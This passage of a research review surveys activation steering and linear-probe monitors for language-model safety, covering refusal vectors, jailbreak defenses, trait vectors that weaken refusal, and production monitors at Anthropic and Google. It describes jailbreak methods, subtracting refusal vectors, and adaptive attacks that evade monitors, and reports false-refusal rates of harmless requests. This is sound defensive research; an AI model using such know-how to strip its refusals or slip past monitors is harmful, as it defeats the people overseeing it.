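The pattern was the same in all seven models tested, whereas unconditionally adding the refusal vector raised refusals of both kinds of prompt. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4%.

The rate of false refusals was low, but the harmless test prompts were easy to tell from harmful ones because they came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training examples. A harmless request that sounds harmful, such as "kill the lights", would be a harder test. The main experiments also don't measure general knowledge or reasoning, although the method can't damage answers to prompts that don't trigger it.

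Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for particular subjects and combined them into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This worked better when the subject differed more in meaning from the rest. The same method can also switch off refusals on chosen subjects by subtracting the refusal vector.

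### A vector for each kind of harm

Some applications need a safe answer instead of a refusal. For example, a character in a crime game has to discuss crime without giving dangerous advice. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means vector for each category of harm, pointing from unsafe text in that category toward safe text. They added this vector at every token. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered model recommended fighting fair.

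They compared two sources of safe text. One was a set of harmless questions that GPT-4 wrote to match each harmful category, and the other was a general collection of instructions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, as judged by GPT-4, at the best layer for each setting:

| Model and category | Unsteered | Matched safe text | General safe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | 70 | 60 | 60 |
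| Llama 2 7B, hate and violence | 80 | 65 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, hate and violence | 92.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | 80 | 0 | 0 |

All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test prompts per category. If so, the true rate behind a 0% result could be as high as about 7%.

Steering with a vector made with matched safe text lowered Llama 3's coherence score by a third or more in every category. Using general safe text lowered coherence much less, and even raised it for adult content. But a vector made with general text also represents the difference in subject, so it may have reduced unsafe replies partly by moving the model off the subject. The helpfulness scores are too noisy to show whether this happened. For adult content, the unsteered Llama 3 scored 0.544 in one comparison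 and 0.867 in the other, a larger gap than any change in helpfulness that Ghosh and colleagues attribute to steering with general text.

On the chat version of Llama 2, SafeSteer scored higher on helpfulness than two earlier steering methods in each of three other categories, with 150 prompts per category. The steered model was slightly more helpful than the unsteered one in two categories and less helpful in the third, terrorism and organized crime, where the score fell from 3.30 to 3.03.

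These scores all measure replies to prompts from harm categories. The main results don't report how often steering causes refusals of harmless requests or how it affects general knowledge, so they don't show how the vectors would affect ordinary use. A deployed system would also need a way to choose the right category vector for each prompt. Ghosh and colleagues say the method isn't good enough to be the only safety filter.

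### Safety as a boundary

Both of these methods push in a fixed direction. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which computes a new direction at each token. It uses a small neural network b, trained on activations from safe and unsafe replies so that b(e) is positive when the activation e is safe and negative when it is unsafe. The boundary where b = 0 can be curved, and the gradient ∇b gives the direction in which b rises fastest from the current activation. The idea comes from control engineering, where engineers use such functions to keep robots out of dangerous states.

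Let d be the change in the activation since the previous token. The method leaves the activation alone if

∇b·d + αb ≥ 0

Otherwise it replaces d with the closest change that meets this condition. With a single boundary, that is

u = d − [(∇b·d + αb) / ‖∇b‖²] ∇b

Suppose b = −2, α = 0.01, ∇b = (0.8, 0.6) and d = (−1, 0). The original change would lower b by about 0.8. The corrected change is (−0.344, 0.492), which raises b by 0.02, or 1% of the shortfall. The main comparison also uses α = 0.01. At this strength, the method mostly stops an unsafe activation from getting worse.

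Tran and colleagues trained the boundary on replies to 320 harmful requests and tested it on 80 others. Nine prompt-based attacks appeared in both training and testing. A tenth, an adaptive attack that optimizes against the defended model, appeared only in testing. Each cell shows the percentage before and after steering:

| Model | Nine attacks: success | Adaptive attack: success | False refusals (XSTest) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Math (GSM8K) |
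|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The near-zero rates apply to attacks used in training. The adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

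Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves performance on the math test, but Qwen2's score fell by almost half. The score was just as low when they cut the steering strength to a tenth, and it was similar with three other steering methods. The cause may therefore be something common to how these methods run the model, rather than the size of the correction. The general-knowledge score did not reflect the loss.

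Stronger steering has clearer drawbacks. In Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 13%, but it also doubled the refusal rate on harmless requests to 60% and lowered the general-knowledge score to 50%. At α = 1, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests and scored 38% on the general-knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%.

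Straight boundaries achieve most of the reduction in harmful replies, and curved ones reduce them further. In another experiment on Qwen2, Tran and colleagues trained neural networks to learn 14 curved boundaries, one for each category of risk, and applied them together. Harmful replies fell from 22.8% to 0.9%. With linear probes, which learn straight boundaries, they fell to 2.9%, about 91% of the same reduction. The defense also depends on how the method corrects an activation. It was substantially weaker when Tran and colleagues used the learned boundary only to decide when to add or remove a fixed vector, much as conditional steering does.

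They also prove that the correction moves an unsafe activation toward the learned safe region. The proof relies on an approximation of how activations change from one token to the next, and it applies only to the function b, not to the text itself. If b misclassifies a harmful reply as safe, the guarantee does not protect against that reply.

### Where steering failed against a long prompt

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had much less success with steering. The attack they studied fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, until the model continues the pattern. They hoped steering would help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resist by making it better at distinguishing its own words from text supplied by the user. They tried one vector for recognizing its own writing and two for the difference between the user's and the assistant's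 turns, at many layers and strengths. Steering was either too weak to affect the attack or so strong that it also disrupted the model's normal use of the prompt.

Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the model had never learned to use such vectors and treated them as noise. To test this, they fine-tuned the model with the vectors in place, but this did not reliably beat fine-tuning without them. They then trained it on tasks that required interpreting the vectors. It learned one task perfectly, but this didn't help it refuse. Unfamiliarity with the vectors is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

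Fine-tuning alone, on about 4,000 examples that included attacks followed by proper refusals, raised the share of appropriate replies to the longest attacks from 56% to 98% on one set of harmful questions. On a set designed to make the model insult the user, the share rose from 4% to 100%. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

The failed vectors represented who was speaking, not harm or refusal, so a harmfulness vector might still work against the same attack. But the experiment shows that a plausible idea about what a model confuses may not lead to a useful vector.

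### How a vector for an ordinary trait can weaken refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making replies shorter or more agreeable. A vector for such a trait can weaken refusal if it points partly against the refusal direction.

Suppose that the first number in an activation measures refusal, the second measures agreeableness, and the model refuses when the first is above 5. The refusal direction is r = (1, 0). A developer computes a unit vector for agreeableness and gets v = (−0.6, 0.8), perhaps because agreeable replies in the examples rarely contained a refusal. Steering along v at a strength of 4 adds 3.2 to agreeableness, but because the cosine between v and r is −0.6, it also subtracts 2.4 from refusal, which can bring it below the threshold.

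A harmful request starts with a refusal value of 10, and an attack lowers that value by 4:

| Condition | Refusal value | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, no attack | 10 | refuses |
| Steering only | 7.6 | refuses |
| Attack only | 6 | refuses |
| Steering and attack | 3.6 | complies |

A developer who tested the steered model only on plain harmful requests would find nothing wrong. Reversing the vector adds 2.4 to the refusal value, so a harmless request that starts at 3 would reach 5.4, and the model would refuse it.

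The apparent remedy is to remove the refusal component from the vector before using it:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

Here v′ = (0, 0.8). Steering with it at the same strength still adds 3.2 to agreeableness, but the refusal value under attack stays at 6, and the model refuses.

### Testing the explanation on nine traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this account on six open-weight chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed difference-in-means vectors for nine traits: sycophancy, openness, self-awareness, hallucination, a survival instinct, a preference for short-term rewards, willingness to accept correction, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

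They then measured how often the steered models answered 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged the content of each reply, which avoids the problems of keyword matching. They tested the requests both as written and with two simple published attacks. Prefix injection interferes with how a refusal begins, and refusal suppression interferes with how it is worded.

Steering toward sycophancy, openness or self-awareness generally made the attacks more successful, while steering toward coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. Steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the changes were typically under 15 points. The paper's opening illustration seems to conflict with this. It shows Qwen 14B's rate on plain requests rising from 4%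 to 42% when the model is steered toward self-awareness, though its average change without an attack was only 3.3 points.

A model steered against LGBTQ rights would look safer on these attack tests, but few developers would want to deploy it. In the Qwen models, the same vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while steering toward self-awareness reduced them.

To explain the differences between traits, Li and colleagues computed each vector's cosine with a refusal direction, which they found using Arditi and colleagues' method. For each model, they correlated the nine cosines with the effects on attack success. They then removed the refusal component from the vectors and measured how much smaller the average effect became:

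| Model | Correlation, no attack | Correlation, prefix injection | Correlation, refusal suppression | Average reduction in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 | 15% |

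The experiment only partly supports the geometric explanation. The correlations are strong and have the expected sign, except for Qwen 3B under prefix injection. But removing the refusal component left at least three quarters of the effect. If that component were the only cause, nearly all of the effect should have disappeared.

Li and colleagues suggest that models have other refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. The correlations may also make the cosine look more important than it is. Each correlation was calculated from nine vectors, and Li and colleagues describe the cosines as falling into two groups, so any other property that differed between the groups could produce a similar correlation.

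They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to alignment with the refusal direction. The evidence is mixed, because the trend across the Qwen models appears under the two attacks but not when there is no attack. The trait vectors also kept their original lengths, so the same multiplier may have pushed some models harder than others.

The tests of general ability are less reassuring than Li and colleagues suggest. They describe the changes as typically below 5%, but steering lowered Llama 2's general-knowledge score from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%, and Qwen 7B's ranged from 42.9% to 58.4%, compared with 46.1% without steering. On a trivia test, each Qwen model's score was identical in every condition, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

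### Harm from harmless-looking and random vectors

*Steering Externalities* (2026) found similar side effects with vectors for following instructions and for producing JSON, a common data format. Both vectors came from harmless examples, yet they weakened refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models, and attacks on the steered models succeeded up to 99% of the time. The steering made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones.

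*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even a vector for concise replies made attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more successful. The paper presents a more optimistic view of repairing vectors than Li and colleagues do. Its corrected vectors kept their intended effects, and for the conciseness vector, removing more than one direction did not improve safety further.

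Steering in a random direction can also weaken refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. A later conference version gives the range as 1% to 13%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, including ones with harmless labels, had comparable effects.

Random vectors probably weaken refusal because a large push in any direction disturbs several of the computations that refusal depends on. A negative cosine with one refusal direction is unlikely to explain the effect. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for these models, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is usually around 0.016 in absolute value, so a random push of length 100 would move the activation only about 1.6 along the refusal direction.

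### Checks before deployment

The most important check is to measure how often the steered model gives harmful answers, both to plain requests and under attack. In Li and colleagues' results, steering that slightly changed this rate on plain requests changed it much more under simple attacks. *Steering Externalities* also recommends adversarial testing of steered models. The tests should include adaptive attacks, which still got past BarrierSteer on Gemma about half the time. The developer needs to test the exact layer, token positions and strength that the product will use, and repeat the tests if any of them changes.

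False refusals rose sharply under high-strength BarrierSteer and under the vector against LGBTQ rights, so they need a separate test that uses harmless requests resembling harmful ones. Tests of general ability should include tasks that require several steps of reasoning, because Qwen2 lost almost half its math score under BarrierSteer while its general-knowledge score stayed the same.

Steering can also change traits that the vector isn't meant to affect, so these are worth testing too. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark applied to three small open-weight models, steering against hallucination could shift political views to the right or the left, depending on the model. Steering to weaken refusal often worsened commonsense moral judgments.

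A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction is quick to compute and can help a developer decide which vectors to examine first. A cosine near zero is not enough to approve a vector, because random directions can also weaken refusal. If the cosine is clearly negative, the developer can remove the refusal component, but should then repeat the attack tests, because most of the effect may remain. If random vectors of the same length weaken refusal as much, the developer should reduce the steering strength before trying to correct the direction.

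A separate filter on finished replies could catch some failures that these tests miss. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) recommends such filters because anyone who can steer a model toward safety can also reverse the steering vector. With an open-weight model, though, users can leave the filter out.

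## Detecting harmful requests with linear probes

Conditional steering uses one vector to detect a harmful request and another to make the model refuse it. A monitor needs only the detection vector, which it uses to measure how strongly a concept is present in the model's activations. A high measurement triggers an action outside the model, such as blocking the request or sending it to a slower, more accurate check. A monitor doesn't change the activations, so it can't garble a reply or accidentally weaken refusal, as steering can, but it can still block harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

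### From a concept vector to a monitor

The model computes an activation e_t at every token t in any case. A linear probe turns it into a score, which is the activation's projection on the concept vector apart from scale and offset:

s_t = w·e_t + b

The monitor combines the token scores into one score for the whole request and flags the request if that score passes a threshold.

How a probe combines its token scores matters most for long prompts. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens that score 5 each, while the other 990 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.94, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt, but the highest score is 5, which reveals the passage.

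Taking the highest score causes false alarms instead. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless 100-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, but a harmless 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to be flagged. A common compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. In a 10-token window, one harmless token scoring 5 and nine scoring −1 average only −0.4, while the harmful passage still averages 5.

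### When harmful requests are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it can swamp a monitor if few requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. With d as the detection rate, f as the false-positive rate and π as the share of requests that are harmful,

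share of flags that are correct = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

For half the flags to be correct here, f would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless request in 10,500.

This is why a company might escalate flagged requests instead of blocking them. If a second classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged. In practice, more harmless requests would probably remain flagged, because those the probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average for the second classifier too.

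The AUC can't show whether the false-positive rate is acceptable, because it depends only on how the scores rank. Adding 2 to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but pushes more harmless requests over a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found similar shifts when developers updated a model but kept the existing probe. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and compared public models before and after an update in 18 cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and at least halved in one, but no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 flagged harmless requests in the example above.

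These increases take little work to fix. In the first half of the study, where most of the large increases occurred, running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases.

### JBShield's two concepts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two concepts in such prompts, harm and the jailbreak itself. (This is a different group from the developers of GCAV.) Its detector flags a prompt only if both concepts are present, since the model's own training should make it refuse plain harmful requests.

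To find the harm vector, they randomly pair 30 harmful requests with 30 ordinary ones and take the first principal component of the differences between their last-token activations. The jailbreak vector comes from jailbreak prompts paired with plain harmful requests in the same way. For a new prompt with activation e, the two scores amount to

harm score = cos(e − μ_ordinary, v_harm)

jailbreak score = cos(e − μ_harmful, v_jailbreak)

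where each μ is an average activation from the calibration prompts. Each score uses its own layer, the one where the two groups of prompts have the least similar activations.

In Mistral 7B, the words closest to the harm vector included "caution" and "warning". For several attacks, the words closest to the jailbreak vector included "sure" and "yes". Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model still detects harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the jailbreak concept overrides the effect of the harm concept.

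JBShield's developers tested it on Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using nine kinds of attack and ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Its accuracy averaged 0.95 and its F1 score averaged 0.94. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes JBShield as the best jailbreak detector without fine-tuning that the paper's researchers knew of.

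Llama Guard, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text, averaged an accuracy of only 0.62 and an F1 of 0.75, but the comparison is doubtful. For one attack on Mistral 7B, its published accuracy is 0.68 and its F1 is 0.81. Zhang and colleagues describe their test as having equal numbers of jailbreak and ordinary prompts, and on such a test an F1 of 0.81 requires an accuracy of at least 0.77. The figures would fit if "accuracy" meant the share of jailbreaks caught and Llama Guard flagged no ordinary prompts. Its real accuracy would then be 0.84, the same as JBShield's published figure for that model and attack.

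The main test also favored JBShield because the researchers calibrated it separately for each attack. When they calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, using Mistral 7B, accuracy usually stayed above 0.84, but F1 fell below 0.2 for one type of attack. They attribute the low F1 to false positives.

A harder test used 850 harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. JBShield correctly let through 97% of them on Llama 2, 94% on Llama 3 and 91% on Vicuna 7B, but only 19% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. It therefore flagged about four in five harmless prompts on those two models, although Zhang and colleagues call the drop in performance slight.

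The rule for setting the thresholds is another problem for real use. It maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so it weights a percentage point of each equally. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, this means that catching one more harmful request offsets flagging about 10,000 more harmless ones.

When JBShield flags a prompt, it can also steer the model by strengthening the harm concept and weakening the jailbreak concept, so that the model writes its own safe reply. In the developers' tests, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%.

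### Why reading a concept is easier than controlling it

JBShield's detector only requires that the harm concept be readable from the model's activations, while its steering also requires that changes along the concept vector affect the reply. A monitor can therefore use information that doesn't affect what the model writes, such as whether a prompt uses a template that many people copy for harmful requests.

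*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the directions used for detection and steering were almost perpendicular in seven models. A probe on the first few tokens of a reply could detect harmful output, but the cosine between its vector and the steering direction was under 0.04 in absolute value in six of the models and 0.112 in the seventh.

The template example also shows how a monitor can fail. A monitor that relied on the template would miss harmful requests written without it and flag harmless requests that used it.

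### What harmfulness probes learn from their training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found failures of this kind in seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on activations at the last token, using one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections. They caught 0% to 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and flagged 5% to 21% of the requests in an unfamiliar harmless collection.

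A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results. One probe for Gemma 3 27B caught none of the HarmBench requests but flagged 10% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. With a higher threshold it would still have caught no harmful requests, and with a lower one it would have flagged even more harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually reached over 95% accuracy when trained and tested on the same collections. This shows that wording alone is enough to tell these collections apart, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on wording.

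The next experiment is more direct. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should label these versions harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to remove the original instruction pattern. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that the probes labeled correctly, with Alpaca as the harmless training data:

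| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless versions, same pattern | Harmless versions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three quarters or more of the harmless versions until the wording changed, which is strong evidence that they had learned the instruction pattern. This may overstate the effect somewhat, because GPT-4o's replacements were meant to sound or look like the original words, and some may still have suggested the harmful request. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts with violent vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

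When Wang and colleagues asked three of these models whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. So the models could make the distinction, even though the probes had not detected it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses this ability by adding a short classification instruction after the user's request and training the probe on the activation at the end of the instruction. The added instruction consistently improved detection on datasets not used in training.

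Other studies suggest that probes can use more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

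*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested linear probes in five open-weight models on 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair were about the same topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying a malicious program and the other for help analyzing it in an authorized investigation. The probes' AUC was at least 0.996 on ordinary test data but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. With their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

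In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one. But a monitor applies one threshold to every topic. If the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 on one topic, and 5 and 3 on another, both pairs are in the right order. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also blocks the legitimate one at 7.

Better contrasting examples can reduce the problem. As with other concept vectors, the harmless examples should resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm. Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs for three models, and these probes recovered the distinction. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, got a similar result for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They added the same conversations without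 the injection to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an injection. For applications included in the training data, this cut the rate of false alarms on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27% across six open models.

### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

In January 2026, two companies published accounts of probes they had developed for large commercial models. All the figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because the models' activations aren't public.

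*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model is writing, a linear probe computes a score from its activations on the prompt and the reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

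The probe is cheap because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost of a probe that reads every layer as

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The complete system needs more computation than the probe alone because it sends some exchanges to the separate classifier. It still needs only about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier Anthropic system that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the complete system adds about 1% to total computation.

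Training such a probe is complicated because the labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange labeled harmful may begin with many harmless tokens, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag those. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's contribution to the training loss by exp(s̄_t), where s̄_t is that average. A position with an average of 3 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. Averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone.

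On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break earlier systems, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

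The full system also ran on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. The paper doesn't report how many of those refusals were mistakes. The same system without a probe had a refusal rate of 0.036%, so the probe mainly reduced the monitor's compute rather than its refusal rate.

In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they tested. The evidence for that ranking is thin. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the version without a probe, and at that rate, 198,000 independent attempts would yield one or none about 48% of the time.

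### Google DeepMind's results on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to study requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read only the input. They report that the findings informed the probes Google deployed in public versions of Gemini.

The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The averaging probe takes the mean score over all tokens. The moving-average probe takes the highest value of a running average. The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any 10 tokens. The figures are error rates in percent:

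| Input | Averaging probe | Moving-average probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Security conversations | 8.20 | 75.41 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Very long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
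| Short prompts | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Conversations | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Very long prompts | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |

The very long prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones had an average length of over 900,000 tokens. Averaging diluted the harmful passage, as in the 1,000-token example, and the averaging probe missed almost every attack. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 14% of the harmless long prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

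The selected probe avoided both extremes, although its training data contained no long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of conversations that gradually became harmful, even though its training data included such conversations.

The best probes performed about as well as the language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sending the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than either classifier alone, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

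These error rates come from fixed sets of prompts. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can evade it much more often, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found for JBShield and as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge for their own probes.

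## How concept activation vectors compare with representation engineering and activation steering

JBShield uses its concept vectors both to detect jailbreaks and to steer the model's replies. Most researchers have worked on only one of these uses, and the two groups use different names for similar vectors. The term "concept activation vector" comes from work on explaining image classifiers, while most work on steering language models since 2023 uses the terms "steering vector" or "representation engineering". The vectors can be identical, because both groups often compute them as a difference in means. Other methods can give very different directions from the same examples, and the direction that detects a concept best is often not the one that steers best.

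### Two lines of research

TCAV leaves a classifier's behavior unchanged, while the steering methods that appeared from 2023 onward are meant to change what a language model writes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes the most common ones, shown here with TCAV for comparison:

| Method | Direction | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Normal of a linear classifier's boundary | Tests whether a class score would rise along it |
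| Inference-time intervention (ITI) | Difference in means, in selected parts of the model | Makes answers more truthful |
| Activation addition (ActAdd) | Difference between two prompts | Steers at one layer and one token position |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Difference in means over many pairs | Steers the model |
| Representation engineering (RepE) | First principal component of paired differences | Detects a concept or steers the model |

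ITI, one of the earliest steering methods, trains a linear classifier, or probe, on each attention head (a part of a layer that passes information between tokens). It steers only the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and it steers them along the difference in means rather than the probes' own vectors.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes representation engineering more broadly, as an umbrella term for examining and changing a network's internal representations to make the network more transparent and controllable. TCAV would count as representation engineering under that definition, although it was introduced five years before the term.

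The papers trace steering to several sources and don't present it simply as an extension of TCAV. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* names the developers of ActAdd and RepE among those who introduced steering vectors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare steering with the older idea of arithmetic on word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" resembles the difference between "man" and "woman". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite the TCAV paper for the general idea that networks may store concepts linearly, not as the source of steering. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas worked on both TCAV and ITI, which makes some influence likely but doesn't show that ITI's method came from TCAV.

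In *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*, Huang and Wang (2025) note that activation steering resembles an earlier method that Huang had worked on with Xu and colleagues, which used safety vectors to make open-weight models comply with harmful requests. They don't claim that either method came from the other. They see the main difference as being that their method steers many layers and computes the strength automatically, while other methods steer one layer at a strength chosen by hand.

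The vocabularies have since started to merge. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, treats linear classifiers, pattern-based vectors and sparse autoencoders as ways to extract concept activation vectors.

### Steering toward Python, French and Arabic

Huang and Wang investigated what concept vectors could control besides safety. They trained a classifier at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate two sets of instructions. Their method uses GCAV's calculation to set the strength of each intervention and skips layers where the classifier is inaccurate.

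For Python, Huang and Wang contrasted ordinary instructions with the same instructions plus a request for Python code. Given a plain request about making American coffee, the steered model responded with a repetitive, simplistic program. Steering away from Python was harder. When a prompt explicitly asked for code, moderate steering did not remove it, and stronger steering cut the reply short. When a prompt only hinted at using a computer, moderate steering removed the code but stronger steering brought it back, which they could not explain.

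They also steered the model to answer English prompts in French and French prompts in English. The French reply began with a few English words and kept adding English translations in brackets, but the English reply had neither problem.

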